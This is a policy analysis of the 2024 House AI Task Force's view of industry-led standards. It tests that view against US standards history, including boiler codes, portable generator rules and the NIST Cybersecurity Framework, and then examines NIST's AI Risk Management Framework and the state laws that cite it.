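# The House AI Task Force Report and NIST's Voluntary Standards as a Model for Governing AI

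## What did the House AI Task Force say about standards?

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives who spent most of 2024 working out what Congress should do about AI. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, launched it in February 2024 and appointed twelve members each (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). Its job was to recommend policy, not to write bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chairman, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Obernolte holds a graduate degree in AI, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) describes almost a year of consultation with executives, officials,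 academics and lawyers.

The Task Force released its report on 17 December 2024. One of the report's fifteen chapters, "Research, Development, and Standards", covers how the United States should agree on technical rules for AI. The members said it should do so the way it does for most other technologies, with private industry leading and the government supporting.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

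A standard is an agreed, documented and repeatable way of doing something. It may be a specification, like the one that lets any Wi-Fi laptop talk to any Wi-Fi router, a test method, or a procedure for managing a company's risks. Standards bodies run the committees that write these documents. They include IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard, ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, and ISO, which does the same work internationally.

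Much of what standards bodies publish is voluntary consensus standards. Interested parties write these standards under open and balanced procedures, and the standards are binding only if a law, a contract or a buyer requires them. Conformity assessment determines whether a product or an organisation meets a standard, through testing, inspection, audit or certification.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private organization that accredits US standards bodies and coordinates the standards system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a Commerce Department agency whose scientists work on measurement. It supports the standards committees with research and expertise but does not regulate anyone.

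### The case for leaving industry in charge

The Task Force contrasted the United States with most other countries, where the government decides what standards it wants and sets them from the top down. In the United States, companies, engineers and other interested parties propose standards and settle them among themselves. In a passage reproduced in ANSI's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024), the Task Force described the system's greatest strength as an open, bottom-up process where "technical merit wins the day." It argued that this process gave the United States its leading position in international standards, a position that China now competes for and that will matter for AI. It warned that federal policies that "deviate from this approach can risk our national interests," so Congress should keep to the bottom-up process.

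Each step is plausible, but there is little evidence for the central one, that merit prevails. To describe the American approach, the Task Force cited the federal government's National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology, the roadmap for implementing it, and ANSI's United States Standards Strategy. These policy documents set out how the system is supposed to work, and were written by those who help run it. Evidence that merit prevails would have to come from the committees and show which proposals competed, which won, and whether engineers outside the contest thought the better one had won. It would also have to separate merit from other reasons a proposal can succeed, such as the size of the company behind it, its patents, or the number of staff it can afford to send to meetings.

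The argument that this process produced American leadership has a similar gap. American companies and research led the world over the same decades, which alone would have given the country a strong influence on standards committees under almost any procedure. The Task Force itself emphasized public research funding. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) cites the Task Force's figure of $2.9 billion in federal spending on AI research and development in 2023.

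Kudrin and colleagues note the Task Force's finding that China had passed the United States in AI patent applications, journal publications and citations. The Task Force saw this as a reason to maintain the existing approach to standards and to work with allies to keep international standards bodies open and rules-based. The same finding could also support a more active federal role in standards.

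### The Huawei listing

The Task Force did give a concrete example of federal policy backfiring. In May 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, placed the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed company with American technology covered by the export rules needs a government licence. The department cited a significant risk that Huawei would act against American security or foreign policy interests.

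As a side effect, the listing kept American firms out of some standards meetings, while Huawei and its affiliates kept attending. Engineers from rival companies show each other technical proposals in standards committees, and Huawei's engineers sat on many of the committees then working on 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. An American engineer who explained a US-developed technology in such a meeting was also sharing it with Huawei. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) told clients that the restrictions prohibited this kind of sharing. An official abstract in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security June 18, 2020* (2020) counts 114 foreign affiliates on the list by then and describes work in standards bodies as important to US technological leadership.

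The government repaired the damage by making an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), effective 18 June 2020, let American participants share less sensitive technology without a licence in voluntary consensus standards bodies where Huawei took part. The Task Force wrote in a footnote that the disruption lasted years, although the rule came about thirteen months after Huawei was listed. The longer count has some merit, because the Bureau had to issue a further rule, for which an official quoted by HSToday thanked NIST.

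The episode supports a narrower claim than the one the Task Force wanted. It shows that security policy can accidentally shut American firms out of a standards committee, leaving them unable to influence the result. This matters for AI because export controls are an active part of policy. But the episode doesn't show whether the committees in question chose on merit, and it is even a little hard to reconcile with that idea. Baker McKenzie's *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Certain Technologies* quotes the Department's worry about Huawei's "pervasive participation" in standards organisations. If merit alone decided, the number of people a company sent would matter much less. The remedy also came from the government, so the case supports careful federal policy more than federal absence.

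### What the Task Force conceded about AI

The chapter praises the standards system, but the members wrote that standards for AI are immature, that the science beneath them has gaps, and that the standards process is slow. They also wrote that many of the evaluations developers and researchers run on AI systems lack rigour. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems, gives organisations only a "theoretical baseline". It can give a company a better idea of what to look for, but it sets no test that a system passes or fails.

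These concessions weaken the main argument more than the Task Force acknowledged. A committee can choose a standard on technical merit only if its members can judge that merit. Engineers can test two designs for a radio link in a laboratory, and the one with fewer errors at the same power is better. Two procedures for showing that a language model is safe to release are much harder to compare, because nobody has settled what a good score on either would prove. When measurement is weak, other considerations influence the choice, and a company's convenience could easily be one of them. The Task Force sensibly recommended more research into measurement and testing, but the need for that research means that AI still lacked the reliable measurements on which the process it praised depends.

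Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same material. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, include his view that present evaluation methods often rely on "vibes", and that industry-led testing and metrics are the solution. He and the report's critics disagree about whether industry will produce them without pressure.

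The Task Force left open whether standards must stay voluntary. It wrote that mature standards matter "whether through regulation or some kind of incentive-based system". This wording separates the question of who writes a standard from the question of whether anyone has to follow it, which debates about AI standards often treat as one.

Private bodies and governments both write standards, and either kind can be mandatory or voluntary. ASME, a private engineering society, writes a boiler code that many American states enforce. Federal officials write the safety standards for cars, which manufacturers must meet. NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, which companies may ignore. Private committees wrote the Wi-Fi standard, which manufacturers may also ignore, though a router that other devices can't connect to would be hard to sell. A legislature can make a private standard binding without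 changing its text by citing it in a statute, and a regulator can do the same by citing it in a rule. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference.

The chapter's argument about top-down and bottom-up systems concerns only who should write the standards. Someone who accepts it could still want Congress to make the resulting standards compulsory for developers of the most powerful models, and someone who wants NIST to write the standards could oppose any duty to follow them.

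The Task Force looked mostly to existing regulators to set legal duties for AI, each in its own field. Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) says that Obernolte told reporters it would be "foolish" to think Congress knew enough to pass one big bill and be done, and that he and his colleagues argued against universal licensing. Under this plan, an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration would judge AI in medical products by its results and could use standards where they helped. The plan fits general-purpose models less well because they don't belong to any single sector.

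### The recommendations, and one omission

ANSI counted 85 recommendations in the whole report, and Iyer and Hendrix quote a figure of 89. The ones that bear on standards ask Congress to do the following:

- Keep the established American approach, with its close collaboration with industry, as the norm for AI. Trade reporters picked this out on the day of release, in Inside Trade's *House task force* (2024).
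- Promote research into how to evaluate and test AI systems, and the standardisation of those tests.
- Maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. H.R. 9326, a later House bill, pursues the same aim with a pilot programme to help organisations host standards meetings in the United States, as ASME's *USA Act Highlights Importance of U.S. Leadership in International Standards* describes.
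- Support NIST in its technical work for federal agencies that use AI, while the White House budget office sets the policy they follow. This comes from the chapter on "Government Use".
- Encourage the producers of AI to develop standards that reduce biased decisions. This comes from the chapter on civil rights.

None of these recommendations would require a private developer to follow a standard. The advice on government use comes closest, because an agency can bind its suppliers by writing a standard into their contracts. The civil rights recommendation is furthest from doing so, because it lets the companies whose systems may discriminate write the standard by which others would judge them.

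The standards chapter describes the AI Safety Institute, the unit that NIST had set up to evaluate advanced AI models, but makes no recommendations for it. Kudrin and colleagues, who summarise all fifteen chapters, list none for it in the other chapters either.

The omission is odd because the two chairmen had already proposed to establish such a body by law. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 9497* (2024), which Obernolte introduced with Lieu on 9 September 2024, would have created a centre to evaluate the robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems. The House Science Committee approved the bill two days later. According to House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google endorsed it. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety rules, did too. The bill went no further, and AGORA's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024),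 an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct.

Politics may explain the gap. All 24 members had to accept the text, and by December the incoming president had promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, on which much federal AI work depended. Obernolte, at least, was still interested. Baksh (2025), in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, reports that he told a committee hearing in February 2025 that he would try again that year.

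### First reactions

Standards organisations welcomed the report. ANSI highlighted its passage about technical merit the day after the release, and ASME's *A.I. Report Highlights Importance of U.S. Standards Leadership* stressed its warning that American leadership needed federal support. Both organisations have a stake, since the Task Force recommended that the country keep relying on them.

Business groups were also pleased, mainly by what the Task Force had declined to propose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) welcomed the sector-specific, risk-based approach. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, was glad that the Task Force preferred to equip existing agencies, including NIST, instead of creating a new one for AI. Route Fifty reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic offered their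 views while the members were drafting.

Support for NIST's role extended beyond industry. In *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report*, the Center for AI Policy, a safety group, supported helping NIST develop AI standards and put them into practice. The group wanted those standards to lead to robust safety measures, while Chilson wanted restraint. Both could endorse standards because the Task Force had left open what would follow from them.

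The critics focused on that opening, and most did not object to who writes standards. In the statements that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Willmary Escoto of the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the push for standards but asked for impact assessments before companies deploy a system and for "real enforcement power". Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, objected that the Task Force would act only after harm had occurred, and compared this with the handling of social media twenty years earlier. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute said the report identified many harms but made few meaningful recommendations to address them. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union praised the attention to discrimination and called for legislation.

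Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the incremental approach but complained that the Task Force "completely punts" on whether federal law should override the growing number of state AI laws. He argued that without an override, the rest of the recommendations might become irrelevant, because the states would supply the binding rules that Congress had not. Venzke, by contrast, wanted the states to keep that power, with any federal law serving as a minimum. The Task Force had described several forms an override could take and proposed a study.

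Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) described the report as mostly broad principles, and Lieu, in Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), called it "only the first step". Kudrin and colleagues, one of whom handled federal policy for Google, were sympathetic to the report, but they wrote in February 2025 that they could not tell if it would shape legislation at all, given the new administration's preference for light regulation. President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI by then.

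## How does the American system of voluntary standards work, and how has it performed?

In March 1901, Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988. The Bureau kept the country's official weights and measures and tested instruments against them, but it had no power to tell manufacturers what to make. When much of central Baltimore burned in February 1904, fire companies came by train from other cities and found that many of their hoses would not fit the city's hydrants. The Bureau collected more than 600 variations of hose coupling from around the country, and a private body, the National Fire Protection Association, adopted a standard coupling. For the most part, government still does the measuring and private committees still write the standards.

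Engineering societies wrote many of the early standards, which sometimes contradicted one another. In 1918 five of the societies, joined by the War, Navy and Commerce departments, set up the coordinating committee that is now ANSI. ANSI accredits standards bodies and approves their documents as American National Standards.

### The duty to use private standards

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, first told federal agencies to prefer private standards in 1980, in Circular A-119. Congress turned the policy into law with section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, which President Clinton signed in March 1996. An agency that needs a technical standard for a regulation or a purchase must use a voluntary consensus standard unless doing so would be inconsistent with law "or otherwise impractical".

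The current Circular (OMB, 2016) defines "impractical" broadly. An agency can reject a standard that would be ineffective, fail to meet its needs, or be less useful than another. If it uses a government standard instead, it must explain why in a report to OMB, sent through NIST. The duty is therefore a strong default that agencies can depart from. It applies only when an agency already wants a standard, and it puts no obligation on private companies.

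A voluntary consensus standards body, as the Circular defines it, needs a process with five attributes:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on equal terms, under transparent procedures.
- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: participants get notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to each other's objections and a fair way to resolve conflicts.
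- Appeals: an impartial process hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after considering objections fairly.

All five concern how a committee works. A committee could satisfy them all and still write a weak standard, so OMB separately asks agencies to consider how much protection a standard provides and whether they could enforce it.

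### From draft to American National Standard

ANSI holds the bodies it accredits to similar rules. Under the 2025 edition of its requirements (ANSI, 2025), anyone with a direct and material interest may state a position, have it considered, and appeal. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) wrote a safety standard for portable generators, PGMA G300, which went through the process between 2014 and 2018. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for the safety of household products, recorded several of the steps in its log, *Voluntary Standard(s)* (2013).

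In August 2014 PGMA invited people to join its canvass, a procedure some developers use instead of a standing committee, in which they send a draft to a list of interested parties and collect their votes. CPSC staff commented on the draft in January 2015, and PGMA published the first edition later that year. In late 2016 PGMA's technical committee began writing new requirements on carbon monoxide, the poisonous gas in the exhaust. PGMA sent the draft to the canvass group, and CPSC staff returned their ballot and comments in November 2017.

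Under ANSI's rules, a developer has to answer objections in writing and show the unresolved ones to the other voters, who can then change their votes. In ANSI's example of a consensus rule, most of the group must return a ballot and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. Anyone who thinks the developer broke its procedures can appeal to the developer and then to ANSI. The canvass group approved the new G300, and PGMA published it on 20 April 2018. ANSI normally expects a review within five years, and PGMA published another edition in 2023.

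A government laboratory can also develop standards this way. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) describes how its information technology laboratory runs its own canvasses under ANSI's rules.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is incorporation by reference, in which a statute or rule cites the standard. The citation covers a particular edition, so when the committee publishes a better one, the old edition stays in force until the regulator amends the rule. Regulated companies may also have to buy copies of the standards they must follow. In 2014 the Office of the Federal Register, which approves these citations, responded by requiring agencies to summarise each standard and explain how people can obtain it. OMB records that some commenters wanted every such standard free online. They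 got part of what they wanted in 2023, when a federal appeals court held that a non-profit group could post incorporated standards without infringing copyright.

Private buyers can write a standard into their contracts, as government agencies can. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, or charge it more. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894 with backing from insurers, who wanted to know which electrical products would start fires.

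Liability is a weaker and less predictable pressure to follow standards. An injured customer can use a company's failure to follow an accepted standard as evidence of carelessness, but the company can still lose in court if it did follow the standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs lacked working radios that could have brought a weather warning. Few other tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt safety devices.

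### Steam boilers

Steam boilers show how strong this pressure can be. Histories of the boiler code commonly report at least 10,000 boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910. Congress had regulated steamboat boilers since 1838, but it left factory boilers to the states, most of which did little. Insurers acted earlier. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered.

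On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died. Massachusetts passed a law in 1907 that set up a Board of Boiler Rules, and Ohio adopted binding rules in 1911. Manufacturers who sold across state lines risked having to design a different boiler for each state. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee, led by John Stevens, who had served on the Massachusetts board, to write uniform rules. The committee heard objections from manufacturers and others before ASME issued the first code, the 1914 edition, in 1915.

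The code was not binding until states adopted it. Manufacturers, who preferred one strict rule to many conflicting ones, supported a society that lobbied state legislatures to adopt it. In 1919 the states' chief boiler inspectors formed a national board to make enforcement more uniform. According to the Supreme Court, 46 states had adopted the code by 1982.

Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even as working pressures rose. The code doesn't account for all of the decline, because steel, welding and automatic controls also improved, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines. The code's effect is also hard to separate from that of the inspectors who enforced it. The success was never purely voluntary, since Massachusetts had binding rules before ASME had a code, and states and insurers enforced the rules that engineers wrote.

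### Control of the committees

Once states enforce a code, a company can gain a lot by influencing it. The Supreme Court considered an example involving the boiler code in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a rival device with a time delay. One of McDonnell & Miller's vice-presidents was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues drafted an inquiry to ASME about time delays after discussing it with the subcommittee's chairman. ASME's staff passed the inquiry to the same chairman, and his answer, sent on ASME's letterhead, suggested that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter against Hydrolevel. The Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under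 antitrust law, although it had not approved the scheme or profited from it.

In the dispute behind *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies openly manipulated a vote on the National Electrical Code. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, and wanted the code to permit it. A panel of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, had approved the proposal, and the full membership was due to vote in 1980. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed within the association, whose board decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. The Supreme Court upheld Allied Tube's liability, holding that the companies could not claim the antitrust immunity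 that protects lobbying of a legislature, even though many governments routinely adopted the code.

ANSI tries to prevent this kind of capture with its balance rule. For safety standards, the usual test is that no single interest category should hold more than a third of the votes, so that conflicting interests check one another. Decisions can also be appealed, both to the body that wrote the standard and to ANSI. The one-third limit would have made the steel companies' plan much harder. It does less to prevent abuse through a private letter between colleagues, as in Hydrolevel. Publishing interpretations and having several people review them helps more in such cases.

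In 2004, Congress added an incentive for standards bodies to follow open and balanced procedures by shielding those that do from "per se" antitrust liability, under which a court condemns conduct without weighing its effects. Contreras (2019) describes how the Justice Department read this condition strictly in a dispute over AMTSO, a group that sets standards for testing anti-malware products. When AMTSO asked the court to dismiss the per se claims, the Department replied that whether AMTSO qualified for the protection was a question of fact.

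Rules requiring balanced participation don't ensure that every group can afford to attend. OMB warns that fees can keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public. In *Agenda and Priorities FY 2027 and/or 2028*, comments from the Consumer Federation of America, Griffin quotes a national commission's 1970 complaint that when interests bargain, "no one bargains for the consumer."

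### Portable generators

That commission had also found industry self-regulation inadequate to protect people from dangerous products, and Congress created CPSC in 1972 in response. In 1981 Congress turned back towards voluntary standards. CPSC must now rely on a voluntary standard if it would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. Where a voluntary standard exists, CPSC can issue a mandatory rule only if it finds that one of these conditions is not met.

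Portable generators tested both conditions. People run them during power cuts, often in a garage or basement, where carbon monoxide builds up. A generator can emit hundreds of times as much carbon monoxide as a car. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) counts at least 1,332 deaths from 2004 through 2021, an average of 74 a year.

CPSC began work on a rule in December 2006. ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Is Scuttling a Rule That Would Save People* recounts that manufacturers said lower emissions would cost too much and that they lacked the technology. Meanwhile, CPSC paid the University of Alabama to build and demonstrate a low-emission prototype. In November 2016 the commissioners voted four to one to propose a limit on emissions. Within seventeen months, UL and PGMA had each published an ANSI-approved voluntary standard with carbon monoxide requirements.

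| | UL 2201 | PGMA G300 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on carbon monoxide emitted | 150 grams an hour | None |
| Shut-off level, ten-minute average | 150 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Shut-off level, instantaneous | 400 parts per million | 800 parts per million |
| Simulated deaths averted, out of 511 | 99.99% | 86.6% |
| Estimated compliance in 2022 | About 5% | About 30% |

To compare the two standards, CPSC and NIST took 511 deaths from 2004 to 2012 and simulated what would have happened if the generators had complied with each one. They ran about 140,000 simulations, covering 37 house designs, three detached garages and 28 kinds of weather. In the simulations, UL's standard prevented nearly all the deaths, while PGMA's left about 69. The simulations may have overstated how well PGMA's standard works, because a shut-off sensor on a generator outdoors may not detect gas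 that drifts into a house. Outdoor generators accounted for 2% of the deaths in the simulations but 6% of all the deaths in CPSC's records.

Both standards went through the same kind of accredited process, so ANSI's approval didn't show which was stronger. This case counts against the Task Force's claim that technical merit prevails, because UL's standard did better in the tests but had about a sixth of the take-up.

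The industry disputed the figures. *#GenerateAction* (2024), a campaign page from the manufacturer Champion Power Equipment, says PGMA's standard protects against 98.3% of carbon monoxide incidents and calls CPSC's proposal an effective ban on portable generators. Incidents are a broader measure than deaths, so this percentage isn't directly comparable with CPSC's. PGMA also told CPSC that over 68% of the generators its members shipped had the required shut-off by the end of 2022. Actual compliance across the whole market may have been higher than CPSC's estimate of 30%, because PGMA's members account for a substantial share of sales and CPSC relied partly on surveys of selected manufacturers.

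The dispute over adequacy matters more, because CPSC needs to show only that one condition fails. CPSC estimates that about 184 of the 1,332 people would still have died if every generator had met PGMA's standard. Manufacturers could reasonably call that 86% reduction adequate, but CPSC thought it inadequate because a feasible emissions limit could prevent almost all the remaining deaths. At the levels CPSC estimated, though, compliance was too low for either standard to deliver most of its benefit. Compliant machines would have prevented only about a quarter of the deaths if they had been spread evenly among the households at risk.

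In April 2023 the commissioners voted 4–0 to publish a revised proposal that combined UL's emissions limit with automatic shut-off. CPSC expected it to prevent 2,148 deaths over thirty years and to produce more than $7 in benefits for every $1 of cost. Power Progress' *Portable gen-set makers concerned about proposed CO rulemaking* reports that manufacturers responded by pointing out that the law requires CPSC to assess whether a voluntary standard meets the 1981 test. A CPSC spokesperson said the agency's analyses had found PGMA's standard less effective than UL's.

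CPSC has still not issued the rule, almost twenty years after it began the rulemaking. The proposals it withdrew in September 2025, listed in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Product Safety Proposed Rules Withdrawn* (2025), did not include generators, and Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan and Commission Nominee* (2026) says the agency still planned a generator standard. According to CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, staff were considering whether to adopt the UL and PGMA standards, and planned to send the commissioners a notice releasing the supporting data in May 2026. CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* from late April to 6 August include none on generators. The commission had no quorum from 2025 until the Senate restored it on 7 August 2026, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

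### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is also voluntary, but a government agency wrote it. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to work with industry on a guide to reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. NIST held public workshops and published the first version a year later. That version grouped security work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company using the framework compares its current practices with the ones it wants and plans how to close the gap. NIST later took a similar approach in its AI Risk Management Framework.

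Companies can use as much of the Cybersecurity Framework as they like, and NIST does not certify compliance. That flexibility made the framework easy to accept, but it also means that two companies can both say they use it while doing very different things. In May 2017, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the heads of federal agencies to use the framework to manage cyber risk. The framework's text stayed the same, and private companies remained free to ignore it.

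The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to find out how many organisations had adopted the framework. In February 2020 it reported that most of the nine agencies responsible for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had no way to determine this. Twelve organisations it interviewed said the framework had helped them, for example by identifying risks, but the agencies had not collected evidence of improvement across whole sectors. Two years later GAO found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and done neither in the other nine.

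The agencies generally could not compel companies to report, and companies had reasons to keep their weaknesses private. GAO's findings therefore leave the framework's effect largely unknown. It may have prevented many attacks, but satisfied users are a poor sample, and nobody had a reliable count of users to compare with non-users. In the pipeline sector, the Transportation Security Administration had relied on voluntary guidelines, but it issued binding security directives within weeks of the May 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline.

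### When voluntary standards reduced harm

Of the three cases, only boilers had a large and lasting fall in harm. A state inspector could shut down a boiler that failed the code, and an insurer could decline to cover it. Families buying generators had no such protection. Most would not have known to look for a UL or PGMA mark, and shops could sell them a cheaper machine without one.

The history of generator standards suggests that the threat of regulation can improve a standard before any rule takes effect. UL convened its generator panel in 2002 but set carbon monoxide limits only after CPSC proposed its own. UL had started a task group on emissions in 2014, so the proposal may have hastened work already under way. PGMA's timing is stronger evidence, since its committee took up the subject in late 2016, as the proposal was coming out. The threat did much less to improve compliance. CPSC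 found the same weakness in the batteries of electric bikes and scooters. It judged many provisions of the voluntary standards adequate but found that products did not substantially comply with them.

Poor compliance with a voluntary standard doesn't settle whether a mandatory rule is worthwhile. CPSC's main estimate for the battery rule put annual benefits at about $100 million and annual costs at about $155 million, although its upper estimate of the benefits was $580 million. For the generator rule, the estimated benefits were seven times the costs, but the rule was still unfinished.

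## What has NIST built for AI?

NIST has written a general guide to managing AI risk, which any organisation can use, and set up a small centre that tests advanced models. Congress ordered the guide, a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, in the National AI Initiative Act. The act became law on 1 January 2021 and gave NIST two years to write the framework with companies, universities and other agencies.

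### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework much as it had written the Cybersecurity Framework. It asked for public input in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and full drafts in March and August 2022, and held three workshops. More than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

The Framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. These characteristics can conflict. For example, removing personal details from training data protects privacy but can make a system less accurate for small groups of people. NIST acknowledges such trade-offs and leaves each organisation to settle them.

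The practical part of the Framework has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes one outcome, such as keeping an inventory of the organisation's AI systems.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out the system's purpose, users and possible harms | 5 | 18 |
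| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and responds to failures | 4 | 13 |

Suppose a bank plans to build a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees, accounts and disputed payments, using a language model bought from a developer. Under Govern, the bank would name an executive responsible for the chatbot, identify the laws that apply, and plan for a failure at the supplier. Under Map, staff would write down what the chatbot is for and who will use it. They might realise that some customers will ask about missed mortgage payments, where a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home.

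Under Measure, the bank would choose its tests. It might ask the chatbot 2,000 real questions, compare its accuracy in English and Spanish, and hire people to try to get it to reveal another customer's details. Suppose it gives wrong answers 3% of the time. Under Manage, the bank would decide whether to launch. It could send mortgage questions to a human, accept the remaining errors and record why, and make sure someone can switch the chatbot off.

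The Framework doesn't determine whether a 3% error rate is acceptable. At 50,000 conversations a month with one question each, that rate would mean 1,500 wrong answers. A second bank could tolerate 10%, run fewer tests, and also truthfully say that it follows the Framework. NIST wrote that an organisation should stop deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, but it left each organisation to decide which risks are unacceptable because a tolerable error rate for a film recommendation would be intolerable for a drug dose. The Framework can therefore improve how a company reaches a decision, but it doesn't rule out any particular decision.

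NIST invited comments on the Framework from everyone but chose the final words itself, without a ballot or an appeal to ANSI, so the Framework isn't a voluntary consensus standard either. In contrast, ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023, was developed by committees, and auditors can certify a company against it.

### The generative AI profile and later revisions

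Version 1.0 of the Framework appeared two months after ChatGPT and says little about systems that write text or make images. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which applies the same four functions to twelve risks, including confident false statements, leaks of personal data, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The profile suggests just over 200 actions, such as testing a model with adversarial prompts before release. Engineers could use this list more easily than the original Framework, but neither document sets a standard for passing.

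The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Framework. This would require substantive changes, because one of the six Govern categories concerns workforce diversity and inclusion, a Measure subcategory covers environmental impact, and the generative AI profile treats threats to information integrity as a separate risk. Recent NIST news through December 2026 includes many new drafts but no revised Framework. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its topic page for AI, lists a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

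Nobody has a reliable count of the AI Risk Management Framework's users, and the same is true of the Cybersecurity Framework. The evidence comes mostly from companies' own announcements and surveys of people who already work in AI governance. Workday, which sells personnel software, went further than most in 2025 by having an outside auditor attest that its AI programme followed the Framework. Even a full count of users would not show whether their systems caused less harm. As late as 2026, NIST published a contractor's report that only outlined a possible way to evaluate whether AI standards meet their goals.

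### State laws that cite the Framework

Colorado and Texas both used the Framework in their laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It required companies using these systems to run a risk management programme, and named the latest version of NIST's Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guides to what was reasonable. A company that found and corrected its own violation could also defend itself by showing that it complied with either one.

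The Colorado provisions never took effect. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, relies on notices to consumers, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. It drops the duty to run a risk management programme, which is where the Framework had mattered most.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The Act does not require companies to follow NIST's generative AI profile, but a company that discovers a violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of the profile or another recognised framework.

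Texas law cites the "most recent version" of the NIST document, whereas federal incorporation by reference fixes a particular edition. NIST can therefore change what counts as a defence in Texas without a vote by the state legislature. Judges may also struggle to say what substantial compliance means for a document made of suggestions, since a company could reasonably skip many of the 200 actions because they don't suit its product.

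### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in Britain, and placed it inside NIST. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help develop its guidelines and tests. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested models from both companies.

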